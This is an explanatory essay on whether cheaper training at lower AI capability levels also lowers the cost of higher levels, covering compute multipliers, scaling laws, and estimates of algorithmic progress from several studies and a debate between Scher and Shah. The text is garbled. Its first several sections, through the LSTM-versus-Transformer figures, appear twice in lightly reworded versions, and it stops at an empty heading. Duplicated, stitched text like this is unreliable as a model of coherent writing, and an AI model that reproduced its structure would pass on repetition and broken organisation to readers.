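# Whether cheaper AI performance at lower capability levels also lowers the cost of higher levels

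## What does it mean for savings at one capability level to carry over to a higher one?

Training an AI model to match last year's best costs less this year because developers have found better designs and training data. Forecasters care about this drop in cost mainly for what it implies about models that nobody has built yet. If the savings apply equally to more capable models, new abilities are also getting cheaper to develop. If they don't, the cost of existing abilities can fall steeply while the cost of new ones hardly changes.

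Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a compact example in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he supposes that a model trained for $10 million solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. Then someone finds a 2x "compute multiplier", an idea that makes training twice as efficient. The 40% model now costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. (Companies, he adds, put the savings into smarter models.)

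The numbers are illustrative, and Amodei says only that improvements typically work this way. But he assumes the same factor of two at both levels. If the idea cut compute by 2x at the 40% level but only 1.2x at the 60% level, the better model would still cost about $83 million. If it cut compute by 5x at the 60% level, that model would cost $20 million. The saving at the lower level is consistent with all of these outcomes. Upward transfer means that an improvement that saves compute at a lower level also saves it at a higher one, and how much transfers has to be measured.

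### Compute, money and the price of use

Amodei measures cost in dollars and treats both new generations of chips and better algorithms as multipliers. This combines savings from hardware with savings from algorithms, which need not grow at the same rate.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers, called parameters, using text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token. By this approximation, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

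The money spent on training also depends on the price of a FLOP. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared the fall in compute with the fall in dollar cost for training image classifiers to the level of ResNet-50, a well-known network from 2015. The compute needed had fallen tenfold. Over a shorter period, entrants in a public contest had cut the dollar cost by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60, because they could also benefit from better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Savings from a cheaper chip carry over to higher capability levels almost automatically, because it lowers the price of every operation in both small and large runs, but this isn't guaranteed for a better algorithm. A developer's total spending also includes more than the cost of one training run. Amodei took at face value DeepSeek's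 figure of about $6 million for training one model, but noted that the company reportedly had around $1 billion worth of chips.

The price of use is what customers pay to run a finished model. It often falls along with the cost of training. Amodei notes that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at roughly a tenth of the price. But the two can also move in opposite directions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training. One of them, asking a model to reason step by step, needed no further training and on many benchmarks improved results more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. However, it made each answer about ten times as expensive to produce.

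Most of the theory concerns training compute. Compute measured in FLOPs is easier to compare across years than spending in dollars, because the amount of computation a dollar buys changes every year.

### Loss and scaling laws

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is its average error at this task, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as the number of parameters, the quantity of data or the compute grows. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. A simple one for compute is

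L = E + a · C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however large the run, because no one can predict text perfectly. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it comes down.

Reducible loss falls slowly as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, restate a widely used fit that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. On that fit, reaching a reducible loss of 1.0 takes about 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and reaching 0.5 takes about 90 times as much. The fit is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that slopes differ between experimental regimes and that a scaling law describes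 the data locally, not universally. This is a reason to be careful about extending the line well past the last data point.

A capability level is any fixed standard, such as a loss value or a benchmark score, that we can track the cost of meeting over time. Benchmark scores are closer to what users want from a model, but loss is easier to work with mathematically.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

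Davidson and colleagues used compute as a common unit to compare improvements that other researchers had tested on different benchmarks. For each improvement, they estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the improved model, then divide that by the improved model's own training compute. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. If the improved model performs like an ordinary model with five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Amodei calls the same quantity a compute multiplier.

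The size of a gain depends on both the standard used to judge performance and the reference method. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. These models use a variant of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, that activates only part of the network for each token. Their gain grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer displaced, but stays at 2x when the same models are compared with an ordinary Transformer.

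Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. A run of 10^22 FLOP with a gain of 3 counts as 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in the size of runs by a 25-fold gain from better algorithms. But they measured the 25-fold gain on image classifiers that only had to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, whereas the largest runs of 2018 went into far more capable systems. Multiplying the two figures makes sense only if a saving at the 2012 level also holds at the 2018 level. Hernandez and Brown called the calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, and argued that 25 was, if anything, too low.

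Ho and colleagues make a related assumption in their main model, that better algorithms act like more parameters and data and leave the scaling law's exponents unchanged. They also tried versions with changing exponents, which fitted their roughly 231 language models nearly as well, accounting for 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out data, compared with about 91% for the main model. This evidence therefore does little to show whether savings were equal at every scale.

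### The gain as a function of scale

Two scaling laws are enough to work out how a gain changes as training runs grow. Suppose that the old method has a reducible loss of a · C^(−α) and the new one b · K^(−β), where C and K are the compute each method uses, and that both share the same irreducible loss. At equal performance the two reducible losses are equal:

a · C^(−α) = b · K^(−β)

Solving for the new method's compute gives K = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The gain is the old cost divided by the new one, C/K, which comes to

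f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale, as in Amodei's example. Otherwise, the gain depends on the size of the run.

If an improvement is worth 2x at 10^18 FLOP, a small experiment by current standards, its value at larger scales depends on the exponents. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the power of C in the formula is 0.2, so the gain rises by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 20x at 10^23 FLOP. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, the power is −0.25, and the same 2x gain disappears near 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that point the new method needs more compute than the old one, about nine times as much at 10^23 FLOP.

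| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Equal exponents | α = 0.08, β = 0.10 | α = 0.10, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 10^19 | 2x | 3.2x | 1.1x |
| 10^20 | 2x | 5.0x | 0.63x |
| 10^21 | 2x | 8.0x | 0.36x |
| 10^22 | 2x | 12.6x | 0.20x |
| 10^23 | 2x | 20x | 0.11x |

A researcher who tested all three improvements at 10^18 FLOP would see the same result each time.

In the table, C is the compute the old method would need. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a study of changes to the Transformer, gives the same convention as one way to report its multipliers. A developer who spends 10^23 FLOP on the new method is at a larger C, where the multiplier can be different. In the growing example, that developer gets the performance of an old-method run about 42 times as large, while the table lists 20x for C = 10^23. Both figures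 describe the gain "at 10^23 FLOP", and a forecast that confuses them is off by a factor of about two.

Small errors in the exponents have a larger effect. Changing β in the growing example from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces the gain at 10^23 FLOP from 20x to about 7x. Published exponents for Transformers vary by more than that. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093, and they cite 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different tokenizer. Comparing the old and new methods therefore requires training both on the same data, rather than taking their exponents from separate studies.

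Gundlach and colleagues did this for small LSTMs and Transformers. Their fits give a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the Transformer. With these rounded values, the formula gives a gain of about 7x at 10^16 FLOP, 14x at 10^17 and 650x at 10^23. I would not put much weight on the last figure, because 10^23 FLOP is roughly a million times the compute of the largest LSTM runs.

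## What does it mean for savings at one capability level to carry over to a higher one?

An AI model that matches last year's best costs less to train this year because developers find better designs and better training data. Forecasters care about this mainly for what it implies about models that nobody has built yet. If the savings apply equally to more capable systems, new abilities are becoming more affordable too. If they don't, the cost of old abilities can drop steeply while the cost of new ones hardly changes.

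Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a compact example in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he supposes that a model trained for $10 million solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. Then someone finds a 2x "compute multiplier", an idea that makes training twice as efficient. The 40% model now costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. (Companies, he adds, put the savings into smarter models.)

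The numbers are illustrative, and Amodei says only that improvements typically work this way. He also assumes the same factor of two at both levels. If the idea gave a 2x saving at the 40% level but only 1.2x at the 60% level, the better model would cost about $83 million. If it gave 5x at the 60% level, that model would cost $20 million. A 2x saving at the lower level is consistent with all of these outcomes. Upward transfer means that an improvement that saves compute at a lower level also saves it at a higher one, and the size of that higher-level saving has to be measured.

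### Compute, money and the price of use

Amodei measures cost in dollars and treats both new generations of chips and better algorithms as multipliers. This combines costs that don't necessarily fall at the same rate.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

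The cost of training also depends on the price of a FLOP. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of ResNet-50, a well-known network from 2015, had fallen tenfold. Over a shorter period, entrants in a public contest had cut the dollar cost by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60, because they could also gain from better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Savings from a cheaper chip carry over to higher capability levels almost automatically, since it lowers the price of every operation in small and large runs alike. Savings from a better algorithm are not guaranteed to carry over in this way. The cost of one training run is also only part of a developer's total spending. Amodei took at face value DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for training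 one model, and compared it with the company's reported stock of chips, worth around $1 billion.

The price of use, which is what customers pay to run a finished model, often falls along with the cost of training. Amodei notes that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at roughly a tenth of the price. But the two can also move in opposite directions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. Asking a model to reason step by step needed no further training, and on many benchmarks it helped more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have, but it also made each answer about ten times as expensive to produce.

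Most of the theory concerns training compute, which is measured in FLOP. A FLOP is the same unit now as it was in 2012, but the amount of computation a dollar buys changes every year.

### Loss and scaling laws

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is its average error at this task, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as the number of parameters, the quantity of data or the compute grows. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. A simple one for compute is

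L = E + a · C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however large the run, because no one can predict text perfectly. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it comes down.

Reducible loss falls slowly as compute increases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates a widely used fit from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in which a reducible loss of 1.0 takes about 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP and halving that loss takes about 90 times as much. The fit is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, but the line may not continue well past the last data point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that slopes differ between experimental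 regimes and treats a scaling law as a local description of the data that need not hold everywhere.

A capability level is any fixed standard, such as a loss value or a benchmark score, that we can track the cost of reaching over time. Benchmark scores are closer to what users want from a model, but loss is easier to work with mathematically.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Davidson and colleagues used compute as a common unit for comparing improvements that other researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They estimate how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match a model with it, then divide by the compute used to train the improved model. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. If the improved model performs like an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Amodei calls the same quantity a compute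 multiplier.

The size of a gain depends on the standard and the reference method used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models built as a mixture of experts, a variant of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) that activates only part of the network for each token. The gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer displaced, but stays at 2x when the same models are compared with an ordinary Transformer.

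Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. A run of 10^22 FLOP with a gain of 3 counts as 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, combining a factor of 300,000 from larger runs with a factor of 25 from better algorithms. But they measured the algorithmic gain on image classifiers that only had to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, whereas the largest runs of 2018 trained far more capable systems. Multiplying the two factors makes sense only if savings at the 2012 level of capability also hold at the 2018 level. Hernandez and Brown called the calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, and argued that 25 was, if anything, too low.

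In their main model, Ho and colleagues make the related assumption that better algorithms act like more parameters and data, and leave the scaling law's exponents unchanged. They also tried other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time. These versions fit their roughly 231 language models nearly as well, typically explaining 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out data, compared with about 91% for the main model. It is therefore hard to tell from this evidence whether savings were equal at every scale.

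### The gain as a function of scale

Two scaling laws are enough to work out how a gain changes as training runs grow. Suppose that the old method has a reducible loss of a · C^(−α) and the new one b · K^(−β), where C and K are the compute each method uses, and that both share the same irreducible loss. At equal performance the two reducible losses are equal:

a · C^(−α) = b · K^(−β)

Solving for the new method's compute gives K = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The gain is the old cost divided by the new one, C/K, which comes to

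f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, as in Amodei's example, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the gain depends on the size of the run.

Suppose an improvement is worth 2x at 10^18 FLOP, which is a small experiment by current standards. If α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the power of C in the formula is 0.2, so the gain rises by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 20x at 10^23 FLOP. If the exponents are swapped, so that α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, the power is −0.25 and the gain disappears at about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that point the new method needs more compute than the old one, and at 10^23 FLOP it needs about nine times as much.

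| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Equal exponents | α = 0.08, β = 0.10 | α = 0.10, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 10^19 | 2x | 3.2x | 1.1x |
| 10^20 | 2x | 5.0x | 0.63x |
| 10^21 | 2x | 8.0x | 0.36x |
| 10^22 | 2x | 12.6x | 0.20x |
| 10^23 | 2x | 20x | 0.11x |

A researcher who tested all three improvements at 10^18 FLOP would see the same result each time.

In the table, C is the compute the old method would need. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a study of changes to the Transformer, gives this convention as one way to index a multiplier. A developer who spends 10^23 FLOP on the new method is further along the curve. In the growing example, that developer gets the performance of an old-style run about 42 times as large, while the table lists 20x. Both figures describe the gain "at 10^23 FLOP", so a forecast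 that confuses them is off by a factor of about two.

Small errors in the exponents affect the estimate more. Lowering β in the growing example from 0.10 to 0.09 cuts the gain at 10^23 FLOP from 20x to about 7x. Published exponents for Transformers vary by more than that. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093, and they cite 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and split text into tokens differently. Researchers therefore have to train both the old and new methods on the same data, rather than take each method's exponent from a different study.

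Gundlach and colleagues did this for small LSTMs and Transformers. Their fits give a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the Transformer. With these rounded values, the formula gives a gain of about 7x at 10^16 FLOP, 14x at 10^17, and 650x at 10^23. The last figure deserves little weight because 10^23 FLOP is roughly six orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs.

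### Constant, growing and fading gains, and ceilings

A constant gain shifts the whole line sideways on a chart of capability against compute, without changing its slope. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, introduces the subject with this picture in its newsletter but immediately warns that it is oversimplified. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that anyone who somehow knew in advance that a gain was constant would need to measure it only once, in a cheap run. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* describes constant gains as more common than improvements to the exponent.

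A gain that grows with scale makes the line steeper. Forethought illustrates this with a hypothetical algorithm that gives a 2x gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000x gain at 10^25. The best-documented real case is the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do harm in small runs, a gain below 1x, but would help in large ones. Researchers with small budgets would have good reason to discard such algorithms.

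Some savings fade at higher capability levels. Forethought cites a study in which data filtering, the removal of poor text before training, helped small training runs but became counterproductive once compute was plentiful enough. Developers who notice this change can return to the old method, so in practice the saving falls to zero rather than becoming a loss. But those who have tested filtering only at smaller scales risk continuing to use it after it becomes harmful.

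Savings do not carry over at all if the new method cannot reach the higher level with any amount of compute. In the scaling law, this means the new method has a higher irreducible loss than the old one. For example, if the new method can never get below a loss of 2.4 while the old one can approach 1.9, the new method may need far less compute to reach 3.0 but can never reach 2.3. The formula for f(C) does not cover this case because it gives both methods the same irreducible loss, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain may be undefined where a method plateaus. If the old method has the higher irreducible loss, the new one can reach levels that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown remark that such comparisons can yield astronomical numbers without much meaning, and recommend looking at the whole curve.

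The benefit of a single improvement can change with scale in different ways over different ranges. Around 2022, for example, developers changed how they divide training compute between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the benefit of this change first shrinks and then grows as training runs get larger.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress means that reaching a capability level some model has already reached takes less compute over time. Frontier progress means that better methods, rather than more compute, raise the best attainable capability.

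Catch-up progress can be measured because both the original system and a later one that matches it with less compute have been trained, so one can count the operations in each run. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image classifiers until they matched AlexNet, and found that the compute required had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

To work out how much of the best result of 2018 came from better methods, one would need to know what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with the compute of 2018, and nobody funded that experiment. Hernandez and Brown define it as taking the 2012 models and adding compute, parameters, enough data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because no one could observe it. The closest imitation they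 could think of was to have physicists and mathematicians unfamiliar with modern machine learning work on the problems without access to modern results, which they judged would be very expensive.

The gap is widest when a capability is new. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so the 44-fold figure excludes AlexNet's own improvement over its predecessors. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to the strength of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They conclude that catch-up figures probably understate progress. That is a reasonable argument about total progress, but it provides little evidence about whether any given saving found at a lower level also applies at a higher one.

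The usual workaround is to train models with the old method at several affordable sizes, fit a scaling law and extrapolate it to the frontier. This relies on the formula for f(C) again, so the result is just as sensitive to the exponents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from many benchmarks together, assumes in its core analysis that better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope. Checking this would require direct evidence of how much capabilities rise at a fixed compute budget, for budgets of very different sizes, which the study leaves to future work.

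A partial check on whether savings carry over is to compare how quickly the compute needed to reach each capability level falls. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed for image classification halved every 7.72 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. If savings had been equal at every level, these rates would have been similar. But few models reached 88%, which was about the best accuracy any model had at the time, so the faster rate may reflect how much compute the earliest of them wasted as much as any improvement in methods.

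## Has the compute needed fallen at every capability level?

The oldest measurements come from image classification. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving roughly every 16 months. Compared with AlexNet, GoogLeNet cut the compute 4.3-fold in 2014, MobileNet 11-fold in 2017, two versions of ShuffleNet 21-fold and 25-fold, and EfficientNet 44-fold in 2019. EfficientNet needed half as many operations as AlexNet for each pass through the training images, and 22 times fewer passes.

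Some of the total depends on how the original researchers ran their experiments. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the measured gain would have been 30x if its creators had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning rate schedule, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment during training. This often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on its final accuracy.

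AlexNet's level is fairly low, with the right label among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate of progress might depend heavily on the level, so they also checked ResNet-50's level, 92.9%. The compute needed to reach it had halved every 17 months, and they were surprised that the two rates were so close. But the second rate is based on a single pair of networks, and it is unclear which compute figures were used. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, lists the compute for this pair as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (a teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day). Those figures imply a 23-fold reduction, but the same list gives a 10-fold one. A 23-fold reduction would mean a halving about every 12 months.

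In machine translation, one new design reduced the compute needed at both a lower and a higher capability level, which makes this evidence more useful for forecasting. A small Transformer outperformed a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, and a larger Transformer outperformed a better system from 2016 with nine times less. However, the two factors aren't comparable, because the 2016 system already benefited from two more years of progress.

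Later work on images found faster progress. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used more than a hundred models to estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

### Language models up to 2023

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a reduction of nearly 3x a year. The total gain over those years was about 22,000x, which implies a slightly slower rate of 2.5x a year. Part of the gain may come from design changes that help more at larger scales.

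The total reduction in compute is extremely sensitive to the halving time. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 90,000 over 11 years. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months gives a factor between about 700 and almost 90 million. In the published version of the paper, Ho and colleagues report a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, and a halving time of 22 months gives a factor of only 64.

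Compute use grew so much in this period that Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to it. This doesn't show whether efficiency savings reached higher capability levels, because even savings at every level could account for only a small share of the improvement when compute grew that much. Their main model also uses a single rate of efficiency improvement for all levels.

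### Separate estimates for each score

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates separately for each capability level how fast the compute needed has fallen. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, fitted a line through them and used its slope to calculate the yearly fall in compute.

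He also recalculated each slope, leaving out one record holder at a time. The last column below shows the lowest and highest slopes as yearly factors.

| Score reached | First model in the data | Record holders | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 16x | 9x–22x |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 70x | 1.2x–10 million x |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 11x | 8x–13x |
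| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 9x | 8x–33x |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210x | 50x–320x |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17x | 14x–26x |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26x | 21x–9,500x |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 17x | 9x–17,000x |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000x | 3,300x–210,000x |

The compute needed fell at every score in the table. It also fell at scores of 50, 55 and 60, by 2x, 11x and 6x a year, but each of those rates is based on just two models released within eight weeks of each other.

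The median across all the levels is 16x a year. The 60x in the title is rounded up from 57x, a weighted mean whose weights Scher chose by judgement. Without the 45-point level, the weighted mean would be about 25x. The record at 45 points starts with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch's estimates. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. The record at this level also covers less than seven months, so converting it to a yearly rate magnifies any error.

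The rates at different levels are not fully independent, because some models set records at several levels. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models probably passed the lowest scores earlier with less compute, but they lack compute estimates or scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 in 2022, but its compute is unknown. Starting with GPT-4 therefore makes the falls at the lowest levels look too steep. The records for 30, 35, 40 and 45 all end on the same day in September 2025, and those for 35 and 40 also start on the same day. The rates at 30, 35 and 40 are therefore similar partly because they are based on the same few models.

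For seven of the nine scores, the range in the last column includes some rate between 10x and 30x a year. The exceptions are 25 and 45, where the fall is much faster even when any one model is left out. The rate does not steadily rise or fall as scores increase, but the data are so noisy that even a large difference between levels could go unnoticed.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in the version that reasons before answering, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and performed better. At the faster estimate of 57x a year, a saving of that size should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap. But Scher chose both models partly because they were near the best compute efficiency of their time. The newer model also needed around 60 million tokens of output to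 complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so some of the compute saved in training went into longer answers.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a public exchange with Scher that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model at the time. He thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute even without much progress. He suggested separate estimates for catching up with such models and with the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

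Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted mean fell to 44x. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about what drove the results, but he still thought the weighted mean had changed a lot for the removal of two data points, so he preferred the median.

Shah's other main complaint was that the results varied too widely. Depending on the capability level and which compute estimates Scher allowed, the yearly fall ranged from 1.15x to 19,400x, and including xAI's Grok 4 pushed one estimate above 10^16. Shah took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, because the answer changed so much with choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that he had little confidence in any particular number, but that the low end was still generally above the 3x he had previously believed. His overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.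 Shah agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

They disagreed more about reasoning models, which Scher scored at their highest effort. Shah thinks a model that is cheap to train but reasons at length may have moved costs from training to use rather than reduced them. Scher counts reasoning training as ordinary progress and argues that the cost of use is usually small in absolute terms. That argument is strongest when the question is whether a capability is available at all. Shah's concern matters more for tasks with a tight budget, where training compute alone doesn't fully measure the saving.

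Scher and Shah also forecast how much compute would be needed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the model that reached 65 with the least compute would use about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

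That date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has revised its index, which reached version 4.3 in September 2026. The leading model at the end of that month scored 58 on the revised scale. A score of 65 therefore no longer represents the same capability level, and checking the forecasts would require running the old version of the index on new models whose training compute is known.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

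Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Shah co-wrote, gets around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It models each score as

score = σ(s · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s a measure of how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

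The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. Only three families had enough public results, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so the estimate depends on just 12 models, four per family, all from one company. Their average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which implies that the compute needed falls about 6x a year. But the estimate varies widely by family. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and including the confidence intervals widens the range to between 1x and 50x.

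Other analyses of the same data give different rates. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from model families, lowers the rate to 2.7x. This is probably too low, because it attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20x.

None of these figures is specific to a capability level. An appendix estimates level-specific figures using almost the same approach as Scher's, tracking the compute needed within narrow bands of capability.

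| Capability band | Models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 12 | 5x |
| 0.9–1.2 | 11 | 3x |
| 1.2–1.5 | 9 | 400x |
| 1.3–1.6 | 7 | 300x |
| 1.4–1.7 | 12 | 10x |
| 1.7–2.0 | 10 | 40x |
| 1.8–2.1 | 8 | 20x |
| 1.9–2.2 | 9 | 10x |
| 2.0–2.3 | 8 | 2x |
| 2.1–2.4 | 6 | 2x |

Compute again fell in every band. The slowest falls are in the top bands, but the method is too noisy to show whether savings shrink at higher levels. The bands from 1.3 to 1.6 and from 1.4 to 1.7 overlap for most of their width, yet their rates of decline differ by a factor of 30. GPT-5 is an extreme example of the noise. It came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that single comparison were treated as a trend, compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

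Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 study and the benchmark study, reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. His best guess, including post-training, is a gain of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. In a simpler comparison, he points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. That implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

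### Differences between developers

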